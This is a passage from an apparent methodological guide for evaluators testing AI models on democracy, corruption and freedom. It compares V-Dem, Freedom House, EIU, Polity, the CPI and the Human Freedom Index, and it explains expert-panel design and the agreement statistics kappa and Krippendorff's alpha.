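Some of the verdicts are compatible. A country can be "free" by Freedom House's standards and an "electoral democracy" by V-Dem's, since the two terms measure different things. "Electoral democracy" is more likely to mislead, because both organizations use the term but define it differently. For Freedom House, it is a minimum standard that liberal democracies also meet, and the United States met it easily with 11, 32 and 49 points. For V-Dem, it is the category below liberal democracy. Both organizations would answer yes to "Is the United States an electoral democracy?", but only V-Dem's yes means that the country does not qualify as a liberal democracy.

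EIU classifies a country as a full democracy only if it scores above 8. The United States fell from 8.05 to 7.98 in 2016 and has been classified as a "flawed democracy" ever since, so a model that attributes the label to the events of 2025 is wrong.

Differences in definition help explain why the scores fell by such different amounts. The liberal index dropped by 0.18, nearly a fifth of its scale, while Freedom House took off 3 points out of 100 and EIU 0.2 out of 10. According to the V-Dem Steering Committee's release statement for version 16 of the data, the largest declines were in checks on the executive, the rule of law, individual liberties, and freedom of expression and the media. These make up most of what the liberal index measures beyond elections. Freedom House's total includes them too, but it also covers questions about property and marriage. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World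 2025* (2025) gave the country 34 points for political rights and 50 for civil liberties, and *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gave it 32 and 49. EIU cut its score for the functioning of government from 6.43 to 5.71, but because this is one of five categories, the cut lowered the overall score by only about 0.14.

V-Dem's formula made the drop in its liberal index larger. The published scores imply that the liberal component fell from roughly 0.89 to 0.74. That change alone would have lowered the index to about 0.66. The index fell to 0.57 because the formula also includes the electoral index, which dropped from 0.84 to 0.74. These estimates are approximate, since V-Dem calculates the index from many simulated values of each component.

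The decline in the electoral index came mainly from the parts that don't rate elections themselves, especially freedom of expression. V-Dem's experts rate matters such as election fraud only in years with a national election, and the United States had none in 2025, so the scores for the November 2024 election carried over. The Steering Committee points out that this limited how far the index could fall in a single year.

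Freedom House likewise relied largely on the 2024 vote when it gave the United States 4 out of 4 for both its presidential and its congressional elections. It considered the 2025 dispute over redrawn congressional districts under a separate question about electoral laws, where it gave the country 3. In the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies with US decline unprecedented*, Staffan Lindberg of V-Dem calls the 2026 midterms the critical test. V-Dem's ratings for 2026 will be the first to include new scores for American elections.

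The date matters even more for Polity, because the Center for Systemic Peace coded the United States as of 20 January 2025, the day of the presidential inauguration. Its rating therefore cannot reflect most of the events that the other organizations were judging. The center lowered the country's score from +8 to 0 and put the executive in the category "Unlimited Executive Authority", mainly because of the Supreme Court's July 2024 ruling that gave presidents broad legal immunity. Polity has so few components that changing one or two can move a country across the threshold for democracy. The center had already placed the United States at +5, just below that threshold, at the end of 2020, and restored it to +8 for 2021.

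Even after allowing for differences in definitions and dates, the raters seem to have judged the same institutions differently. EIU credited the courts with keeping the decline small. Pew Research Center notes that V-Dem's measures of judicial and legislative constraints fell to their lowest levels in over 100 years. Freedom House took a position between these two, reporting that courts upheld many challenges to the administration but that the Supreme Court often let its measures stay in force while cases continued. "Unlimited" is the hardest of these judgements to defend as a description of the year. In October 2025, for example, a federal court permanently blocked a presidential order that would have made voters prove their citizenship, although the government appealed.

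Nobody can say exactly how much of the gap between V-Dem and EIU comes from the raters, because EIU does not publish its answers to individual questions. But the three organizations that still publish regular ratings agree that the United States became less democratic or less free in 2025. EIU gave the country its lowest score since the index began in 2006, and V-Dem gave it its lowest liberal democracy score since 1965. An evaluator can therefore set a secure reference answer for whether these ratings rose or fell in 2025, but needs to name an index first to set one for how democratic the United States is.

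### Matching the index to the definition

The evaluator should write the definition first and then look for the index closest to it. If Ana's view of democracy is the standard, V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index fits well. For Tomas's view, the evaluator should use V-Dem's participatory index or International IDEA's rating of local democracy.

| What the question is about | Suitable reference | Main drawback |
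|---|---|---|
| Fair elections and the freedoms they need | V-Dem's electoral index | Election scores may be several years old |
| Courts and legislatures that restrain the government | V-Dem's liberal index | Also falls when the electoral index falls |
| Citizens' say outside national elections | V-Dem's participatory index, or International IDEA's local democracy rating | International IDEA gives no uncertainty estimate for local democracy |
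| The rights and freedoms that individuals enjoy | Freedom House | Includes much that is not about democracy |
| Democracy in a broad sense, including public trust | EIU | Answers to individual questions are unpublished |
| Patterns of authority in earlier decades | Polity | Downloadable data end in 2018 |

Choosing an index because it is famous, or because its scores look plausible, reverses this order. An evaluator who believes that democracy in the United States is in fair health will find EIU's score reasonable, while one who is alarmed about it will prefer V-Dem's. Either could then mark models down for disagreeing with the evaluator's politics. This is less likely if evaluators choose the index before looking at the scores for the countries in the test.

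### Recording the version and the year

Democracy indices with the same year in their titles can cover different years. Freedom House names each edition after the year of publication, so *Freedom in the World 2025* covers 2024. It gives the United States a score of 84. EIU names its index after the year it covers, so *Democracy Index 2025* covers 2025 and came out in 2026. An evaluator who used both 2025 editions would compare a US rating from before the change of president with one from after it.

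The rules can also change between editions. Since its 2018 edition, Freedom House has required 30 points for civil liberties before it calls a country an electoral democracy, so a country could have lost the label that year even if nothing had changed at home. The V-Dem Institute states in its annual *Democracy Report* that the report's views are the authors' own and not an official position of the project, so V-Dem scores should come from the dataset rather than the report.

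A complete record for one reference answer might read: "United States, V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index, dataset version 16, situation on 31 December 2025, 0.57, 68% interval 0.51 to 0.62, election indicators from November 2024." Someone who repeats the test two years later can use this record to tell whether a change in a model's score came from the model or from the reference.

### Keeping the interval

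If a question asks what V-Dem published, only the published figure is correct. The interval matters when the evaluator uses the index as evidence about the country itself. The whole interval for America's electoral score, 0.69 to 0.79, is far above the 0.5 threshold for that part of V-Dem's test for democracy, so uncertainty about the score gives no reason to doubt that the country passes it. Some comparisons are much less certain. Italy's liberal score for 2025 was 0.64, just above the top of the American interval for that score, but Italy's score has an interval too. If the two intervals overlap, "Italy is more democratic than the United States" is a poor item for a test with one right answer.

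The record should include the interval's percentage too. A 68% interval leaves about a one-in-three chance that the true value lies outside it, even if the model is right. The V-Dem Steering Committee quotes 68% intervals for the United States in the text of its release statement but draws 95% intervals, which are considerably wider, in the chart. Freedom House and EIU publish no intervals, but that doesn't make their scores more certain. An evaluator who uses those scores should not treat a gap of a point or two as meaningful.

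### Why averaging the indices doesn't help

An evaluator who averages the four ratings can change the result by choosing which indices to include. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, V-Dem's liberal score, Freedom House's total and EIU's score are 0.57, 0.81 and 0.77, which average about 0.72. Using V-Dem's electoral index instead of its liberal score raises the average to 0.77, and adding Polity to the original three lowers it to 0.66. None of these averages corresponds to a definition of democracy that anyone has defended.

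Averaging helps when several people measure the same thing and make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel out. But these indices differ partly because they measure different things. If V-Dem leaves out public trust and EIU includes it, the average includes it at a reduced weight that nobody chose.

The best argument for averaging is that the indices usually agree. Møller and Skaaning found a correlation of 0.90 between EIU's index and V-Dem's electoral index across all the countries they compared, but only 0.22 for Western Europe and North America. Some of that drop is expected, because countries that all score near the top differ little and small disagreements can reorder them. But for an evaluator who tests models on Western democracies, the ranking depends largely on the choice of index.

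It is better to report a model's agreement with each index separately. If a model's ratings follow EIU closely and V-Dem loosely, they may reflect a broader idea of democracy, one that includes public trust and effective government. The evaluator can then investigate that possibility, which a single averaged score would hide.

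## Reference sources for corruption and freedom

Whether an official took a bribe is a question of fact, but the people who know the answer have strong reasons to hide it. Most published measures of corruption therefore record what informed people believe, and those beliefs can be wrong. Freedom, like democracy, is hard to measure mainly because people disagree about what the word means.

### How the Corruption Perceptions Index works

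Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025* (2026) is the 31st edition of the best-known corruption ranking. The Corruption Perceptions Index (CPI) scores only the public sector, rating 182 countries and territories from 0 (highly corrupt) to 100 (very clean). Transparency International, an anti-corruption organization based in Berlin, combines 13 assessments from 12 institutions rather than judging countries itself. The judgments in these assessments come from specialists or business executives. V-Dem, EIU and Freedom House each supply one of the assessments.

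These assessments use different scales, so they need converting first. Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index Technical Methodology Note* (2025) gives the formula:

Rescaled score = 45 + 20 × (country's score − baseline average) ÷ baseline standard deviation

The baseline figures come from an earlier year of the same source. A country one standard deviation above a source's baseline average gets 65 from that source. Transparency International reverses any scale on which a high number means more corruption, and caps the results at 0 and 100. A country needs at least three rescaled scores to get a CPI score, which is their simple average.

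Transparency International's *CPI 2025 Ranking Table* lists rescaled scores from the nine sources that rated the United States. Six rely on specialists (S&P Global, V-Dem, the World Justice Project, the PRS Group, the Bertelsmann Stiftung and EIU), and three are surveys of executives (by the World Economic Forum, the business school IMD and the consultancy PERC).

| Source | What the raters judged | Period | US score |
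|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global | Risk that businesses face bribery | Late 2023 | 85 |
| V-Dem | How pervasive political corruption is | 2024 | 72 |
| World Justice Project | Whether officials use their office for private gain | February to June 2025 | 70 |
| PRS Group | Patronage, nepotism, secret party funding, close ties between politics and business | September 2024 to August 2025 | 69 |
| Bertelsmann Stiftung | How well safeguards stop officeholders abusing their position | January 2022 to January 2024 | 67 |
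| EIU | Bribes, misuse of public funds, oversight | As of September 2025 | 67 |
| World Economic Forum | How common bribes and diversion of funds are | March to August 2025 | 62 |
| IMD | Whether bribery and corruption exist | February to May 2025 | 51 |
| PERC | How serious a problem corruption is | November to December 2024 | 37 |

The average is 64.4, published as 64. Four of the nine assessments ended before the change of president in January 2025, so the score is a poor reference for questions about corruption in 2025. The executives were also harsher than the specialists in all three surveys. If PERC had left the United States out of its survey, which otherwise covers only Asia and the Pacific, the score would have been 68.

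Transparency International publishes a standard error with each score:

Standard error = √((N − n) ÷ (N − 1)) × (standard deviation of the country's scores ÷ √n)

N is the total number of sources, 13, and n is the number that rated the country. The American scores have a standard deviation of 13.6, so the standard error is 0.58 × (13.6 ÷ 3) = 2.6. The 90% confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the score, from about 60 to 69.

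That interval is probably too narrow for an evaluator's purposes. The first part of the formula treats the 13 sources as the only possible ones, so if all 13 rated a country, the standard error would be zero, however much they disagreed. An evaluator who wants to know how corrupt a country is should also allow for what other raters might have said. Without that part of the formula, the American interval would run from about 57 to 72, and even that does not account for any error that all the raters share.

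A single source can substantially change a country's CPI score. Azerbaijan scores 30, but it would score 21 without the World Economic Forum's survey of executives, which put it at 84. The other six assessments put it between 14 and 32. An evaluator should look at the separate scores before using a country whose sources disagree this much in a test.

### V-Dem's index and bribery surveys

V-Dem's Political Corruption Index averages four parts with equal weight: corruption in the executive, the wider public sector, the legislature and the courts. It runs from 0 for the least corruption to 1 for the most, the reverse of the CPI and V-Dem's democracy indices, so a model that treats 0.9 as a good score is wrong. Evaluators can use the parts separately, for example to ask only about corruption in the courts. Agreement between V-Dem's index and the CPI is only weak evidence that either is right,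 because Transparency International uses V-Dem's index as one of the CPI's 13 sources.

In bribery surveys, people or firms report whether an official demanded a bribe from them or whether they paid one, usually in the past year. Our World in Data's *Corruption* (2016, revised 2025) presents such figures from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime and the World Bank. These surveys measure respondents' experience of bribery rather than a country's reputation for corruption. However, some respondents forget or are afraid to answer, and household surveys don't detect high-level corruption, such as a minister selling a mining licence.

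Transparency International says the informed opinions in the CPI "generally correlate highly" with citizens' reports of bribery. If so, an evaluator could use either. Researchers have tested whether perceptions match more direct measures and found mixed results.

### Digging up roads in Indonesia

The most direct test is *Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality* (Olken, 2009). Olken estimated how much government money had gone missing from small road projects in 477 villages in East and Central Java, and compared the estimate with what villagers believed.

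Engineers dug ten samples, each 40 centimetres square, out of every finished road and measured the rock, sand and gravel. Surveyors collected prices in neighbouring villages and asked workers about their wages. The team also built four test roads to find out how much material normally disappears during construction. Olken then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village had reported spending. On average, roughly 24% of the spending was missing.

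The survey asked 3,691 adults how likely they thought corruption was among various officials, from the president down to the village head, and in the road project. About 36% saw some likelihood of it in the road project or declined to answer, which Olken treated as a sign of suspicion. Villagers' suspicions contained some information, but very little. Where missing spending was 10% higher (for example, 26.4% instead of 24%), the share of suspicious villagers was only about 0.3 percentage points higher.

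Poor measurement of the roads could have produced such a weak link, so Olken split each road's samples and price quotations into two halves and used one half to correct for errors in the other. The correction made the link only slightly stronger.

A better explanation is that officials hid the theft well. Villagers know what sand costs, and they were more suspicious where the accounts overstated prices. They cannot easily tell how many truckloads went into a road, and overstated quantities barely affected their suspicions. On average, nearly all the missing money came from overstated quantities, and none came from overstated prices.

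Perceptions were also biased. Better educated people and men suspected more corruption than others in the same village who were judging the same road. A 10% increase in schooling was associated with a rise of about 2% in the probability of suspecting corruption, more than double the effect of a 10% increase in missing money.

These biases could reverse a comparison between villages. People in ethnically mixed villages suspected more corruption than people elsewhere, even though less money was missing in the mixed villages. Olken suggests that distrust made villagers watch the project more closely. Attendance at meetings where officials accounted for the money was 22% higher in mixed villages.

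Anyone relying on perceptions would also have misjudged a remedy. In the wider experiment that included these villages, Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, found that certain government audits cut missing spending by eight percentage points. Villagers' perceptions barely reflected the improvement.

The way officials hid the money should worry anyone who relies on experts, because officials who can choose how to steal will prefer the methods that observers are worst at noticing. The comparison with the CPI is imperfect, since its sources are specialists and executives rather than Indonesian villagers, and a government is much larger than a road.

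### Experts' guesses and people's experience

Razafindrakoto and Roubaud (2006), in *Peut-on se fier aux bases de données internationales sur la Corruption ?*, tested experts on a question with a measurable answer. Between 2001 and 2003, national statistics offices asked more than 35,000 adults in the main cities of eight African countries whether they had been victims of corruption by officials in the past year. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud then asked about 350 researchers, officials and development workers to estimate the share who had said yes.

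On average, 13% of people had said yes, but the experts guessed 52%, and about 94% of them guessed too high. This would matter less if they had ranked the countries correctly, but the correlation between their guesses and the survey results was −0.13, which is indistinguishable from zero with eight countries.

| | People who reported corruption | Experts' average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | 15.2% | 38.0% |
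| Togo | 9.6% | 59.2% |
| Benin | 8.7% | 53.7% |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 16.5% | 58.2% |

The experts gave Togo the worst figure of the eight countries and Burkina Faso the best. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud suspect that Togo's authoritarian government coloured the experts' view of everyday bribery there. Fewer than 10% of Togolese respondents said that democracy worked well in their country, compared with an average of 61% across the eight, so they were evidently willing to criticize the government and probably not too afraid to report corruption.

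The experts' guesses correlated with the World Bank's corruption index (−0.67, where the minus sign means agreement because the scales run in opposite directions), but the household results did not. So experts can agree with a published index and still be badly wrong about how often ordinary people pay bribes. These results don't show that the World Bank's index is wrong, since it also covers theft and favours at the top of government, which the household survey left out.

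Studies of more countries disagree about how serious the problem is. Donchev and Ujhelyi (2013), in *What Do Corruption Indices Measure?*, used surveys from 58 countries. In their largest estimate, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of people who had experienced corruption moved the perception indices by less than half a standard deviation. Rich countries and countries with Protestant traditions looked less corrupt on the indices than their residents' experience implied. Large countries looked more corrupt, perhaps because observers react to the number of scandals rather than to the share of people affected.

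Charron (2015), in *Do corruption measures have a perception problem?*, reached a much more favourable conclusion from a survey of 85,000 people in 24 European countries. Reported experience, citizens' perceptions and experts' ratings agreed closely, and outside factors had little influence on perceptions. The two findings may be compatible, because Donchev and Ujhelyi also found that perception indices respond more to differences among fairly clean countries than among very corrupt ones, and Europe has many fairly clean countries.

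Perception indices seem least reliable for tracking short-term changes in corruption. *Measuring Corruption from Household Income and Consumption Micro-Data* (Sarullo, Gorodnichenko and colleagues, 2025) looks for public employees who spend more than their income would explain, a possible sign of bribes. Over short periods, the popular indices correlated only weakly with this measure, and sometimes in the wrong direction. An evaluator could therefore use the Corruption Perceptions Index to conclude that people see Somalia, which scores 9, as more corrupt than Denmark, which scores 89, but should not use it to decide whether bribery rose last year.

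### What counts as corruption

Better measurement would not settle every case. The Marenian roads minister who legally gave a contract to her brother's firm is corrupt under one definition and not under another. The same goes for a company that donates to a party and then gets the tax law it wanted, or a mayor who gives every municipal job to loyal supporters. Some people regard these as legal corruption, others as ordinary politics.

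The CPI does not resolve this, because its sources count different things as corruption. S&P Global's analysts mainly consider whether a business will have to pay bribes, while the PRS Group is more concerned with patronage, secret party funding and suspiciously close ties between politics and business. The United States scored 85 from S&P Global and 69 from the PRS Group. Transparency International's *The ABCs of the CPI* presents combining sources as an advantage because it gives a fuller picture than any one source. That is reasonable for a general ranking, but an evaluator cannot tell from a score of 64 what the raters counted as corruption.

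The mixture also varies by country. Transparency International says the CPI covers "state capture by narrow vested interests", but only two of the 13 sources mention it in their questions: the African Development Bank's ratings of African countries and the World Bank's ratings of poorer ones. Neither includes the United States. Ang (2024), a political scientist, argues that corruption did not necessarily disappear as countries grew richer but became more sophisticated and harder to see. The CPI also excludes money laundering, tax fraud and the lawyers and accountants who help with them. A high CPI score is therefore not enough to support a model's statement that a rich country is "among the least corrupt in the world".

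### Three meanings of freedom

Lena, a Marenian, wants to start a newspaper. No law forbids it and nobody has threatened her, but she has no money for a printing press. A local official could also revoke her licence at any time without giving a reason, although he has never done this to anyone. Is Lena free to publish?

Lena is free to publish if freedom means that other people do not interfere. Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) contains the best-known defence of this idea, which he called negative liberty. On this view, Lena's poverty is a misfortune that takes away her ability to publish but not her freedom to.

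Lena is not free if freedom means a real ability to act. Amartya Sen's *Development as Freedom* (1999) judges freedom by what people can actually do and be, so a right that she cannot afford to use is worth little. G. A. Cohen attacked the distinction between poverty and interference. If someone boards a train without the money for a ticket, a guard will remove them by force, so lack of money does expose people to interference. A defender of Berlin can reply that the guard is only protecting the railway's property, but then the argument is about property rather than freedom.

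Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) would also count Lena as unfree, but because of the official. Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, meaning that nobody has unchecked power to interfere with you. A slave whose kindly master never gives an order is still a slave. Critics answer that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so Lena loses little if the official is almost certain to leave her alone. Pettit replies that a slave could then become freer by flattering the master, which seems wrong.

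### Freedom House and the Human Freedom Index

Freedom House's questions draw on more than one of these ideas. Most of its civil liberties questions concern interference, by the state or anyone else, but one covers equality of opportunity, which is closer to capacity. Freedom House also awards up to 40 points for political rights, giving more to countries where citizens can choose and remove their rulers, a check Pettit would see as protection against domination.

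The Human Freedom Index, which the Cato Institute in Washington and the Fraser Institute in Canada publish together, follows Berlin in defining freedom as the absence of coercive constraint. It rates personal freedoms such as speech, religion and movement, along with five economic areas: the size of government, property rights and the legal system, sound money, freedom to trade, and regulation. It leaves out the right to vote on the grounds that democracy is a way of choosing a government and that majorities can restrict freedom too.

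Freedom House has for years rated Argentina Free and Singapore Partly Free, while the Human Freedom Index has ranked Singapore above Argentina. Singapore loses many Freedom House points because its governing party has won every general election since 1959 and the authorities tightly control protest. The Human Freedom Index also penalizes limits on protest and speech, but it has no separate penalty for a lack of political competition, and Singapore's open trade and light regulation raise its score. Argentina's competitive elections help its Freedom House rating, while its long record of high inflation and trade controls lowers its Human Freedom Index score.

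If an evaluator asks "Is Singapore freer than Argentina?" and uses either ranking as the answer key, the evaluator can mark a model's answer wrong only because it weights low tariffs and competitive elections differently from that ranking.

### Does Freedom House favour American allies?

Freedom House long received most of its funding from the American government, and critics have accused it of rating countries friendly to the United States too generously. Since nobody knows the true level of freedom in a country, researchers can look for this bias by checking whether the differences between Freedom House's scores and other raters' scores depend on a country's relations with the United States.

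In *Subjective Measures of Liberal Democracy* (2000), Kenneth Bollen and Pamela Paxton separated what several sets of democracy ratings for 1972 to 1988 had in common from what was peculiar to each rater. Relative to the common view, Raymond Gastil, who produced Freedom House's ratings at the time, scored Marxist-Leninist countries too low and predominantly Christian countries too high.

Nils Steiner tested the accusation about allies more directly in *Comparing Freedom House Democracy Scores to Alternative Indices and Testing for Political Bias* (2016). He checked whether countries with close ties to the United States scored better with Freedom House than on other indices. He found strong and consistent evidence of this for the years before 1988 but only weaker signs afterwards.

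Freedom House's defenders can point out that the clearest evidence of bias concerns a period when one man did most of the rating, before Freedom House had its present team of analysts and reviewers. They can also say that a gap between two indices doesn't show which one is biased, or whether they just define freedom differently. Both replies are reasonable, and Freedom House's recent cuts to America's own rating make crude favouritism less plausible. But its analysts start from the previous year's scores, so an old bias could take a long time to disappear.

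An evaluator can guard against the problem by repeating the test with V-Dem's data on civil liberties. If a model appears to underrate American allies compared with Freedom House's ratings but not with V-Dem's, the error may be in Freedom House's ratings rather than the model's.

### Choosing the source and the wording

A reference answer should be named after what its source recorded. "Corruption" is too broad a name for any of the sources here, and "freedom" is too broad for either freedom index.

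| What the question is about | Suitable source | Wording for the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| A country's reputation for corruption among specialists and executives | CPI | "Perceived public-sector corruption" |
| Corruption in one branch of government | V-Dem's separate corruption measures | "Judicial corruption, as estimated by V-Dem's experts" |
| How often people encounter bribery | A household survey | "Share of adults who reported a bribe in the past year" |
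| Theft from a particular project | An audit or engineers' estimate | "Spending that the estimate could not account for" |
| Political rights and civil liberties | Freedom House | "Freedom, as rated by Freedom House" |
| Freedom from coercion, including in business | Human Freedom Index | "Personal and economic freedom, excluding political rights" |
| Real capacity to act, or freedom from domination | A stated definition and a rubric | "Freedom in the sense of …" |

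For example, "Was Togo more corrupt than Burkina Faso in the early 2000s?" should not have "yes" as its reference answer. The experts whom Razafindrakoto and Roubaud questioned would have said yes, but residents of the two capitals reported more corruption in Burkina Faso. The evaluator could instead ask, "In which capital did a larger share of adults report corruption by officials?", with Ouagadougou as the reference answer. If the evaluator keeps the original question, the answer "Togo had the worse reputation, but people in Burkina Faso's capital reported more corruption" should get full credit.

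## Collecting expert ratings and measuring disagreement

Sometimes no published index covers the question, perhaps because it concerns one city, an event from last month or a meaning of freedom that none of the indices uses. The evaluator then has to find people who know the subject, collect their ratings and work out why they disagree. V-Dem has recruited more than 5,000 experts to provide such ratings, and Coppedge and colleagues describe its procedures in enough detail for a much smaller project to copy them.

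### Choosing the experts

V-Dem divides its questions into about 15 surveys on subjects such as elections, courts and the media. Few people know more than two to four of these subjects well, so V-Dem recruits separately for each survey and has used an average of 38 experts per country over the years. It aims for five experts on each question and usually signs up seven or more, because some never finish. Five is a sensible minimum because it makes an unusual score easier to identify. If only two experts rate a country and they give it a 1 and a 4, nobody can tell which score is unusual. If three more experts also give it a 1, the evaluator knows that the 4 needs explaining.

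V-Dem selects people by five criteria:

| Criterion | What V-Dem looks for | Purpose | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject | An advanced degree, publications or a respected position, such as former high-court judge | Keeps out people who would have to guess | Few people qualify in small countries |
| Ties to the country | At least three of the five are nationals or permanent residents | Limits Western or Northern bias | Taking part can endanger people in repressive countries |
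| Seriousness | Willingness to spend time on the survey and think carefully | Prevents careless ratings | Staff have to review applications and replace people who give up |
| Impartiality | No close ties, past or present, to parties, senior officials or politically affiliated institutes | Keeps out advocates | Loses some people with inside knowledge |
| Professional variety | Academics and practitioners from different institutions | Avoids the blind spots of one profession | Hard to achieve: about 70% of the experts work at universities |

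The rule about nationals affects the scores. V-Dem checked whether experts' sex, age, education, employment or opinions about democracy predicted their ratings. The only consistent pattern it found was that experts judged their own countries more harshly than outsiders did. If five Marenians rate Marenia and five foreigners rate its neighbour, Marenia may look worse by comparison than it is.

V-Dem uses "impartial" to mean independent of parties and governments. Impartial experts still have a view about what democracy is, as all experts do. Where V-Dem cannot find impartial people, it recruits experts with a range of political views. That is a good approach to any contested concept, because five people who share Ana's idea of democracy would agree about Marenia, but someone like Tomas would disagree with them. After collecting the ratings, the evaluator can ask each expert what democracy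 requires and check whether the answers predict the scores.

In *What Makes Experts Reliable?*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2018) used six V-Dem questions to study which experts were more reliable. They counted experts as more reliable if their ratings were closer to those of others who had rated the same cases, after allowing for differences in how they used the scale. Experts who felt more confident were more reliable on five of the six questions, while gender and residence in the country made little consistent difference. As a simple knowledge check, the researchers used scores from 0 to 100 that V-Dem had asked experts to give 12 countries for democracy. Experts who had scored Sweden below 50 or North Korea above 50 were less reliable on four of the six questions, although the effect was usually small.

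Surprisingly, experts who did not consider elections important to democracy were not consistently less reliable. This is probably because V-Dem asks about specific matters, such as whether the government harasses journalists, and people can agree about those without sharing a definition of democracy. An evaluator should likewise ask for narrow ratings and combine them afterwards. However, Marquardt and colleagues' measure rewards agreement with other experts, so an expert who is right when everyone else is wrong counts as unreliable.

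Recruiting experts takes more effort than most evaluators will expect. Baret, Révai and colleagues describe how the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, looked for computer scientists to judge whether AI could answer questions from a school science test. It approached 170 experienced researchers, of whom 44 replied and 18 completed the survey. More than half of those offered €800 finished, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship of a report. At the overall completion rate, an evaluator who wanted five experts for each of 20 countries would have to contact more than 900 people.

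V-Dem keeps its experts' names secret and will neither confirm nor deny that a particular person took part. Some experts live under governments that might punish them, and others live in countries that could become repressive later. Governments also have reasons to pressure experts, since international organizations use V-Dem's scores. Because the names are secret, outsiders have to trust V-Dem's account of who its experts are. An evaluator can reduce the need for such trust by publishing each person's scores under a code, along with the number of nationals, academics and practitioners on the panel. In a small country, however, even a description like "retired judge" may be enough to identify someone.

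### Writing the questions

V-Dem describes every point on a scale instead of leaving experts to decide what "somewhat" means. For example, one question covers election violence by people other than the government and its agents. A score of 0 stands for widespread violence with many deaths or refugees, 2 for limited outbreaks that last a day or two in a small part of the country, and 4 for no violence. Specialists drafted and reviewed V-Dem's questions for about two years before a pilot in 2011. In the pilot, more than 120 experts rated 12 countries, one easy and one hard from each of six regions. V-Dem then revised the questions again.

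A small project can run its pilot on two countries: an easy one to check whether the experts understand the scale, and a hard one, such as Marenia, to find where the wording doesn't work.

V-Dem also asks experts to state their confidence in each rating on a scale from 1 to 100, and uses the answers when it combines the scores. Someone who follows today's courts closely but knows little about those of the 1950s can still rate both periods without claiming to know them equally well. But this doubles the number of answers each expert has to give, and some people are confident by temperament. Marquardt and colleagues' results suggest that stated confidence deserves some weight, but the evaluator should still look into a confident outlier.

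### Cases that several experts share

Most experts rate only the country they know. If Marenia's experts rate its press freedom 2 and Corland's experts rate theirs 3, Corland may have the freer press, or its experts may be more generous. Two raters can see a case alike but score it differently because they read the scale differently. This is a scale-use difference, which statisticians call differential item functioning. Evaluators can detect it only if the raters score some of the same cases.

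V-Dem creates some of this overlap by asking experts to rate a second country. Between 600 and 700 have done so, rating about 2.5 countries each. At first, V-Dem encouraged them to choose countries with very different histories, which showed how one person used the whole scale. It now directs them to countries that have few links with others. But few people know two countries well, and V-Dem's tests showed that this overlap was too small to make scores fully comparable.

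V-Dem therefore also uses anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of invented cases that contain everything needed to answer a question. For a question about how easily citizens can stand for election, an evaluator might write:

"Any adult may stand. Candidates pay a deposit of one month's average wages and get it back if they win 5% of the vote."

Everyone who rates this case has the same facts. If Marenia's experts give it a 2 and Corland's give it a 3, the gap cannot come from what they know about either country. The evaluator has reason to suspect that Corland's experts also score Corland's real elections generously. A measurement model can use such gaps to correct the ratings.

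In 2015 and 2016, 599 experts from 94 countries rated V-Dem's first 116 invented cases, which covered 31 questions. V-Dem now has cases for nearly every question that experts answer, and it rewrites cases that produce inconsistent ratings. To save time, experts typically see cases for only a fifth of their questions, and they may decline to rate any of them. Rewriting can't remove the risk that people judge a two-sentence description differently from a country where they have lived for 40 years.

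These cases may reveal only small differences. *Anchoring the Experts* (Bakker, Edwards and colleagues, 2014) used invented parties in the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which specialists place political parties on scales such as economic left and right. It found only limited evidence that experts in different countries used the scale differently. An evaluator could expect larger differences on a word such as "freedom", and including a few invented cases is less trouble than discovering those differences after publication.

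### Kappa and alpha

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases to which two raters give the same score. But people who say "democracy" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a measure for two raters who sort cases into categories, allows for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by luck) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by luck)

Suppose Ana and Tomas each judge whether 100 countries are democracies. Both say yes to 40 and no to 30, so they agree on 70%. Only Ana says yes to another 20, and only Tomas says yes to the last 10, so Ana says yes to 60% overall and Tomas to 50%. If they had answered at random at these rates, they would be expected to both say yes 30% of the time (0.6 × 0.5) and both say no 20% of the time (0.4 × 0.5), for 50% agreement by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

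Kappa can mislead when nearly every case belongs in one category. If Ana and Tomas classify 100 well-established democracies, they might both accept 90 and each reject a different five. They agree on 90% of the cases, but two people who each accept 95% would be expected to agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is −0.05. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports the raw percentage next to kappa for this reason, and an evaluator should do the same.

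In its basic form, kappa also treats a 3 against a 4 as no better than a 0 against a 4. Krippendorff's alpha can take the size of a disagreement into account. As its inventor explains in Krippendorff (2011), *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, it also works with any number of raters and with missing ratings:

Alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by luck)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the raters agree no more than they would by chance. For a scale with equal steps, the observed disagreement is the average squared difference between scores for the same country. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference across all pairs of scores in the set, regardless of country.

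Two raters score four countries from 0 to 4:

| | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Country 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rater B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

They differ by one point on every country, so the observed disagreement is 1² = 1. The eight scores form 28 possible pairs, whose squared differences add up to 96, an average of 3.43. Alpha is 1 − (1 ÷ 3.43) = 0.71.

The correlation between the two raters is 1.00 because a constant gap doesn't affect correlation. Kappa is −0.23 because the raters never give a country the same score. Alpha falls between the two because the raters agree except that B scores every country one step higher than A. This gap makes no difference to a ranking of the four countries, but it matters if a country needs a score above 2 to count as a democracy. Only Country 4 then qualifies on A's scores, while Country 3 also qualifies on B's.

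Subtracting a point from each of B's scores would raise alpha to 1. This adjustment would be right if B is merely more generous, but not if B has learned of reforms in all four countries that A missed. If B also scores the invented cases one point higher, generosity is the better explanation.

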